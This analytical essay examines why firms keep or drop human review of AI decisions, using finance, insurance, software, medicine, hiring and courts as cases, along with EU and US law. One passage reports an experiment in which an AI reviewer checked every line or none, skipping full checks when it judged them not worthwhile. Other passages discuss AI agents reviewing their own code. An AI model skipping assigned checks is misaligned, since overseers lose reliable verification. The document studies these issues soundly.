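In 2025 Ki handled $1.11 billion in premiums, and its claims and expenses came to 91.3 percent of premiums on its preferred measure (Araullo, *Ki posts major profit jump in first year as standalone insurer*, 2026). That ratio improved by another 7.2 points in the first half of 2026 (Intelligent Insurer, *Algorithm-led Ki sharpens underwriting margins as H1 profits surge*, 2026).

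Ki's success shows that an algorithm can take on commercial risks profitably and on a large scale. But Ki depends on lead insurers such as Brit, which it grew out of, to set sensible prices, much as an index fund depends on active investors. Brit's ratio in 2025 was slightly better than Ki's, at 89.3 percent, though the two companies insure different business and calculate their ratios differently.

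### Job cuts that firms link to AI

Chubb, the largest commercial insurer in the United States, plans to cut its workforce by about 20 percent over three to four years as it introduces more AI, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Insurance Business' *Chubb to cut up to 20% of workforce in ‘radical’ AI drive* reports that the company aims to automate 85 percent of its major underwriting and claims processes. A person may still approve the result of an automated process, so software won't necessarily make 85 percent of the decisions.

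Chubb's chief executive wrote in the company's annual letter to shareholders that technology would replace people entirely in some businesses and make them more productive in others. In most insurance, he added, "people still want to deal with people."

Banks are also cutting jobs. In May 2026 Standard Chartered said it would cut almost 8,000 jobs, and its chief executive described the change as replacing "lower-value human capital" with technology. Daily Sabah's *HSBC CEO appeals to staff not to fight AI* (2026) also reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI had cut staff at banks, technology companies and professional services firms by about 5 percent in a year. Mortgage Professional America's *Banking giant to axe nearly 8,000 jobs in sweeping AI overhaul* reports that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, expects to lose about 4,000 contract and temporary roles over three years. But Wells Fargo's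 chief executive said in December 2025 that the bank had not reduced its staff because of AI.

These figures are weak evidence about human review. Standard Chartered's cuts are in support functions, where most people don't approve loans. A bank could cut thousands of support jobs and keep every underwriter. It could also let software approve every loan without cutting any jobs.

### Engineers who review code they didn't write

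Software companies have gone further than most insurers in turning the people who did the work into reviewers. The AI company Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct the work and review the results.

The filing also reports that code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. A 2006 study of code review at Cisco by the software company SmartBear found that reviewers missed many more defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. Reading 4,500 lines at that speed would take nine hours. Engineers probably skim much of the code or rely on automated tests and other AI systems to check it. A company can therefore keep human review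 and still have a lot of code that no person has read closely.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

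The right has exceptions. A firm may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Reviewing decisions only on request costs much less than having a person check every application. If a lender refuses 10,000 people and 200 of them object, it needs to pay for only 200 reviews.

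A German case tested what counts as an automated decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. So having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But the ruling sets no figure for how often a lender must depart from a score to show that it isn't drawing strongly on it.

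The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness and systems used to assess risk or set prices for their life and health insurance. Developers must design the systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The lender or insurer must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

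The Act doesn't require a person to approve each loan or policy. A bank could probably comply by having a trained team monitor thousands of automated approvals and step in when something looked wrong. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported.

Article 22 and the Act's categories for credit and insurance cover only individuals, so a company buying cyber insurance falls outside both. CFC's promise that an underwriter approves each Lane Assist quote therefore seems voluntary, and the firm could withdraw it if rivals did well without such a check.

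### What American law requires

American lenders must generally tell rejected applicants why, but they can let software make the decision. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *Wither AI* that the federal law on licensing mortgage loan officers doesn't require AI systems to hold a license, although regulators and other laws still call for a responsible person. One person can be responsible for a system that decides thousands of applications.

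Insurance regulators mostly supervise insurers' controls. By late 2025, 23 states and Washington, DC had adopted some form of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model bulletin on AI, according to Araullo's report on CFC. In 2026, 12 states began testing a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems.

Several states go further for health insurance, where a refusal to pay can leave a patient without treatment. Their laws apply when an insurer decides that care isn't medically necessary.

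| State | Took effect | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2025 | Only a physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care |
| Maryland | 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care |
| Texas | 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision to refuse care, even in part |
| Nebraska | 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care |
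| Arizona | 2026 | A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgment |

These laws still let software approve treatment by itself, much as Freddie Mac let Loan Prospector approve mortgages but not reject them. Requiring a person to review only denials costs less than reviewing everything, and denials are where a mistake saves the insurer money and harms the patient.

The state laws leave a large gap. Most people with insurance through work have plans in which the employer pays the medical bills itself, and federal law largely exempts those employers from state insurance rules. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which makes the future of those laws less certain.

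### Review that exists mainly on paper

A rule requiring a doctor to decide doesn't guarantee that the doctor reads the file. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had flagged treatments that didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches.

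Cigna disputed the report's account and said the process covered treatment that patients had already received. The program was simple matching software, not modern AI. Still, 1.2 seconds is too little time to read a patient's records.

Employers can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the machine. STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said the algorithm was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions. But staff who followed the target would have had little room to use their own judgment, because 1 percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours.

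In commercial underwriting, the time left for review depends on how many quotes each person handles. Underwriters in the September survey spent 49 percent of their week on manual work and 51 percent on judgment, according to hyperexponential's *Underwriting edge report 2026* (2026). If software took over all the manual work, an underwriter handling twice as many quotes would have about as long to think about each one as before, but one handling five times as many would have about 40 percent as long. Databricks reports that CFC's underwriters are on course to handle two to five times as many quotes.

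More accurate software makes it harder for reviewers to stay alert. In *AI can make insurance cheaper, but 99% accuracy won't cut it* (Sellers, 2026), the head of Novella, an insurance wholesaler built around AI, argues that insurers can't accept the error rates other industries tolerate. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who reads ten files a day will see about one mistake every two weeks. The reviewer could save a lot of time by approving every file unread and still be right 99 percent of the time.

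The share of decisions that reviewers change is therefore useful but hard to interpret. In Poland, a government program used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. That might mean that the software was excellent or that the clerks had stopped questioning it. At the Chinese small-business lender, by contrast, the AI had recommended rejecting 61 percent of the loans that officers made. Those officers clearly had the power to overrule the AI, although they didn't always use it well.

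A firm can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by secretly adding files with known errors to their work. If they approve 90 of 100 such files, they are catching a tenth of the errors. CFC's announcement of Lane Assist gives the tool's speed, but not how often underwriters change its quotes or how many planted errors they catch.

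## Which features of finance carry over to other decisions made by AI

A firm has a financial reason to keep paying for human review if the chance that the reviewer catches an error, multiplied by the loss the firm avoids, is greater than the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay. This rule applies to mortgages, medical scans and job applications, but the numbers are very different in each.

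### When a review pays for itself

Suppose reviewing a decision costs $50, the review catches one error in every 200 decisions, and the delay costs nothing. If an error would cost the firm $8,000, the review saves an average of $40 per decision, so the firm drops it. If an error would cost $20,000, the review saves an average of $100, so the firm keeps it. The firm breaks even if an error would cost $10,000. But if waiting for the reviewer also costs $60 per decision in lost business, the total cost of review rises to $110, and the firm drops it even when an error would cost $20,000.

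Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a version of this rule that allows for reviewers who miss errors. Leaving delay aside, a review is worthwhile if:

chance of error without review − chance of error after review > cost of review ÷ loss per error

In the example, the software might get 1 percent of decisions wrong and the reviewer might miss half of those errors, so 0.5 percent of decisions would still be wrong after review. If the software's error rate falls to 0.1 percent and the reviewer still misses half the errors, the break-even loss rises from $10,000 to $100,000.

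Adding a reviewer can also lower accuracy. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), software working alone was right 92.7 percent of the time. Passing some cases to a reviewer who was right 95 percent of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6 percent, but a reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time lowered it to 91.3 percent.

A firm that can tell which decisions are doubtful can save money by reviewing only those. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork and calculated how much of their output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors to 1 percent. The person had to check everything when the models gave no indication of their confidence, but only 49 percent when they cited sources and stated their confidence. Even then, the remaining errors stayed within the limit in only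 17 of 20 tests. In the example, halving the number of reviews without missing any more errors would lower the break-even loss to $5,000. But when the models summarized real fund documents, their stated confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying mistakes.

Firms may have to pay reviewers extra to read carefully. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that this cost rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a firm can't watch its reviewers, so it pays them for each correct decision. Reading a file carefully takes effort that a reviewer values at $20, and the software makes one mistake in 200 files. A reviewer who approves everything unread still gets paid 199 times out of 200, so careful reading is worthwhile to the reviewer only if the firm pays at least $4,000 per correct decision.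 Planting errors in one file in ten would reduce that to about $190, still far more than the $20 the effort is worth.

### When other people bear part of the loss

Now suppose an error causes $20,000 of harm, but the firm pays only $8,000 of it and customers or strangers bear the rest. For each decision, the review saves the firm $40 and costs it $50, so the firm drops it. But the review was preventing $100 of harm per decision, so society loses a net $50 each time. The firm may drop the review even if it has no competitors.

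Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a firm that decides how much to spend on checking its AI systems. The firm spends more if it has to pay for a larger share of the harm those systems cause. As that share approaches zero, the firm loses its reason to check. The model isn't based on data, but it helps explain why lenders may be an unusually favorable case for voluntary review, since a lender that approves a bad loan loses its own money.

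Laying off reviewers can also hurt other firms, because people who lose their jobs buy less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms automate too much because each ignores the sales its layoffs take from competitors. In an industry of 100 equal firms, a firm that lays off a worker might bear only about 1 percent of the lost sales, so the problem is worst in industries with many small competitors. The model is very simple, with one industry and identical firms, and the effect would be small if laid-off reviewers quickly found other work.

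### Features that made finance quick to automate

Six features of finance made it easier for firms to replace human decisions, or riskier to keep them:

- **Results in money.** A lender can compare the profit on loans that software approved with the profit on loans that underwriters approved.
- **Fast feedback.** A trader can learn within seconds that a price was wrong.
- **Many similar cases.** A model can learn from millions of past loans or insurance claims, and the firm can spread its cost over millions more.
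- **Customers who switch on price.** A small saving can attract business from a rival.
- **Easy entry.** A new firm can start with software and never hire reviewers.
- **Low loss per error.** One bad car loan doesn't threaten the lender, so the lender can afford to experiment.

Not every financial business had all six features. Life insurers wait many years for results and can lose a great deal on one large policy, and they left more of their underwriting to people than car insurers did. This fits the list but isn't an independent test, because the list comes from the same cases. The table applies the features to four other fields.

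| Feature | Software | Medical diagnosis | Hiring | Court judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results in money | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Rarely |
| Fast feedback | Often | Sometimes | Months or years | Rarely |
| Many similar cases | Yes | Yes, especially scans | Yes, for common jobs | Some, such as small debts |
| Customers who switch on price | Often | Seldom, if insurance pays | Applicants aren't the customers | No |
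| Easy entry for rivals | Yes | No | Yes, for recruiters | No |
| Low loss per error | Usually | Often not | Usually, for the employer | Often not |

### Software is the closest match

Automated tests can find many programming mistakes within minutes, and a new company can sell software without anyone's permission. We therefore expect human review of software to come under pressure early.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 61 percent received no review, and AI systems alone reviewed most of the rest. Judging from the paper's figures, in projects with both AI and human authors, a person helped review about 30 percent of the AI-written changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones. But about 26 percent of people's comments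 on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent for human-written changes.

Open-source projects often rely on volunteers and may not compete for customers, so they are only a rough guide to companies. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering managers, 47 percent said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written, and 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

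Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. And in an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while overlooking defects that produced no visible failure.

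Human checks haven't disappeared, though. The same paper cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields. In that study, 74 percent of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, but people didn't necessarily check every result.

### Medicine, hiring and the courts

In medicine, a rare mistake can justify a lot of checking. If a missed cancer causes $500,000 of harm, a $100 second reading of each scan is worthwhile even if it catches only one missed cancer in 4,000 scans. The hospital may still not find it worthwhile, because much of the harm falls on the patient. Catalini and colleagues expect doctors to remain valuable partly because someone must accept liability for the diagnosis, even when a machine produces it.

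An employer has good reason to interview the last few candidates, since a bad hire can be expensive. It has much less reason to check the applications its software rejects. If ten other applicants are equally good, wrongly rejecting one costs the employer almost nothing but may cost the applicant months of pay. The employer never sees how the rejected person would have done, so it may not discover the mistake. Applicants can't easily punish the employer by going elsewhere, because they usually don't know why they were rejected.

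For most court cases, the history of trading floors is a poor guide to what will happen to judges, because courts don't lose business to faster courts. A defendant can't choose a cheaper judge, and nobody can open a rival criminal court. Some commercial disputes are an exception, because the companies can agree to use a private arbitrator, and arbitrators compete on speed and cost.

Public bodies can lose effective human review even without competition. A court with a backlog may want judges to approve drafts quickly, and a government may want to save money. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that systems meant to save officials time can make them less likely to question the results. It notes that states such as Maryland and Texas are adding human review requirements for government AI, but cautions that a reviewer may not be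 enough if the system encourages deference.

### Why finance may understate the pressure

When older software took over routine loans, underwriters could move to unusual files, because nobody had written rules for those cases. A general AI system can read a self-employed borrower's tax returns, ask for a missing document and explain an odd payment, so people may have fewer difficult cases to move to, or may keep them for less time.

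Reviewers can also speed up their own replacement. When an underwriter corrects an AI system, the correction can become training data for the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". An underwriter who refused to help would gain little if underwriters elsewhere kept supplying corrections.

People kept some work in the past because software for a narrow task had to earn back its development cost from that task alone. A system that costs $10 million to build costs $500 per decision if one firm uses it for 20,000 decisions, but 50 cents if many firms share it for 20 million. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks that depend on computer vision, such as inspecting products. It estimates that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11 percent of this work, measured by pay, but that the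 share would rise sharply if one service supplied the whole economy.

AI can also take over the checking. In the earlier example, a $50 human review catches one error in 200 decisions. If a cheap AI reviewer catches four out of five of those errors first, the person finds only one in 1,000 decisions, and the break-even loss per error rises from $10,000 to $50,000. However, the AI reviewer may miss more errors than the firm expects. Catalini and colleagues warn that it may make the same mistakes as the system it is checking if the two are similar.

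An AI reviewer may also skip work that doesn't seem worthwhile. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements after learning how often the drafts contained errors. In almost every review it checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two near the error rate at which the expected time lost was the same either way. At an error rate of 5 percent, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30 minutes, the model checked every line in 54 percent of reviews.

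### Why finance may overstate it

Liability can make an error far more expensive for a hospital or an engineering firm than for an online lender. Licensed professionals also face a personal risk, because a doctor who approves an unsafe treatment, for example, may lose the right to practice. Licensing also makes it harder for a company with no doctors to enter the market and undercut its competitors. But these protections depend on law and professional rules, and a legislature could allow software to do more of the work.

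Some customers will pay to deal with a person. A patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis, and a family may want to talk to somebody before borrowing a large sum. But if patients are like the German savings bank's customers, a doctor who explains the AI's diagnosis without examining their scan may satisfy them.

Full automation may also be too expensive. Li and colleagues argue that raising an AI system from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy. A firm may then save money by permanently leaving part of the job to people. This is a good reason to expect some human work to last, but the people in the paper's model do the work that the AI leaves unfinished and don't necessarily check the work it has completed. And if many firms share the system, each pays less of the cost of improving it.

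When errors take years to show up, an organization may have reason either to keep human review or to drop it. A hospital may keep its doctors because it would need ten years of patient records to show that software was safer. But a distant loss also matters less to a firm today. Suppose the $20,000 loss comes ten years after the decision, and the firm could earn 10 percent a year on its money. The loss is then worth only about $7,700 today, so the $50 review saves about $39, less than it costs, and the firm drops it. A manager who expects to leave within three years may give the loss even less weight.

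Some harms that appear late are also hard to trace to a single decision. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) points out that many automated decisions can add up to serious harm even if none looks important on its own. It cites evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. A reviewer checking one apartment's rent at a time might have approved every price.

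### What a mandate changes

If a law requires every lender in a country to pay for the $50 review, no lender there can undercut the others by skipping it. Borrowers will probably pay most of the cost. A foreign lender that serves the same borrowers online keeps a $50 advantage unless the law covers it too. Mandated review is therefore likely to last longest where the work is local or the law applies to everyone who serves local customers. A software company that sells worldwide faces much more competition from companies under other laws than a hospital does.

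Governments can also withdraw a mandate, as the SEC withdrew its protection of manual quotes. The case for doing so grows as software improves. If a $50 review catches an error in only one of every 2,000 decisions, and each error costs $20,000, the review prevents an average of $10 of harm per decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to serve mainly as stopgaps, though they think such limits could allow time to find better solutions.

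A mandate for human review is more useful if somebody checks that the reviewers understand what they are reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes such a check for AI developers. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Auditing a sample would cost much less than examining every project. Bodkin and colleagues know of no developer that has committed to such audits. A regulator could question loan or medical reviewers in a similar way.

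### Liability, insurance and certification

Instead of requiring a review, a government could make the firm pay for all the harm its errors cause. In the earlier example, the firm would then face the full $20,000 loss and choose to keep the $50 review. It could also look for a cheaper check that worked equally well, which a mandate might not allow. But liability works poorly if victims can't prove what caused their loss, or if the firm has gone bankrupt by the time they sue.

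Liability also gives firms a reason to keep human review only while reviewers improve the results. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* argues that ordinary contract law and the law on compensation for harm can govern autonomous systems, but it still predicts that human oversight will erode. If a $1 automated check catches every error that a $50 human review would, a firm that pays for all its errors will choose the automated check. Lawmakers who want a human judge to hear defendants for reasons of fairness would therefore need to require one by law.

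An insurer that covers a firm's liability could make human review a condition of the policy. A firm that makes 100,000 decisions a year would spend $5 million on the reviews and prevent $10 million in losses. If the insurer covers all of those losses, it could reduce the firm's premium by $7 million and both would be better off. The insurer needs enough past claims to know that the reviews work, and these are hard to get for a new AI system. It may also accept automated controls in place of human review, or drop the condition to win customers from another insurer.

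Customers could ask for certified human review, much as mortgage buyers set standards for lenders, but a careful review and a careless one can produce the same approved file. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a supplier can credibly certify good oversight only by promising to pay if the results are bad. Even then, a court may refuse to enforce a promised payment much larger than the actual loss. Certification also does little for people who aren't the customer, such as job applicants.

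A mandate for human review seems most useful when outsiders bear most of the harm or when people value a human decision for its own sake. When victims can identify the harm and the firm can afford to pay for it, liability is probably better because it lets the firm find the cheapest effective check.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Society loses little if firms drop reviews that no longer catch much. The concern is that firms might also drop reviews that prevent more harm than they cost. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how many errors a review catches, how much harm each error does to everyone affected, and what the review costs, including delay. Companies rarely publish all three together.

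A firm could measure the value of human review by randomly sending some AI decisions to a reviewer, letting the rest through unchecked, and tracking both groups long enough for late errors to appear. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would also need to track rival firms that use similar AI under the same law, and see whether firms whose reviews have been shown to help lose customers or investors and then drop the reviews.

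Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would show how much firms delegate to AI, but not why they do it.

The EU's AI Act may provide a useful comparison because, from December 2027, its oversight duties for credit decisions will cover loans to individuals but not to companies. If banks reduce human oversight only for company loans, the law is probably helping to preserve it for loans to individuals. Researchers would still have to account for other differences between the two kinds of loan.

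Researchers may get an answer sooner by studying software, because many errors appear within days and companies already differ in how much code their engineers read. A similar study of cancer diagnosis might take a decade, and the hospital would probably have replaced the AI system several times by then.
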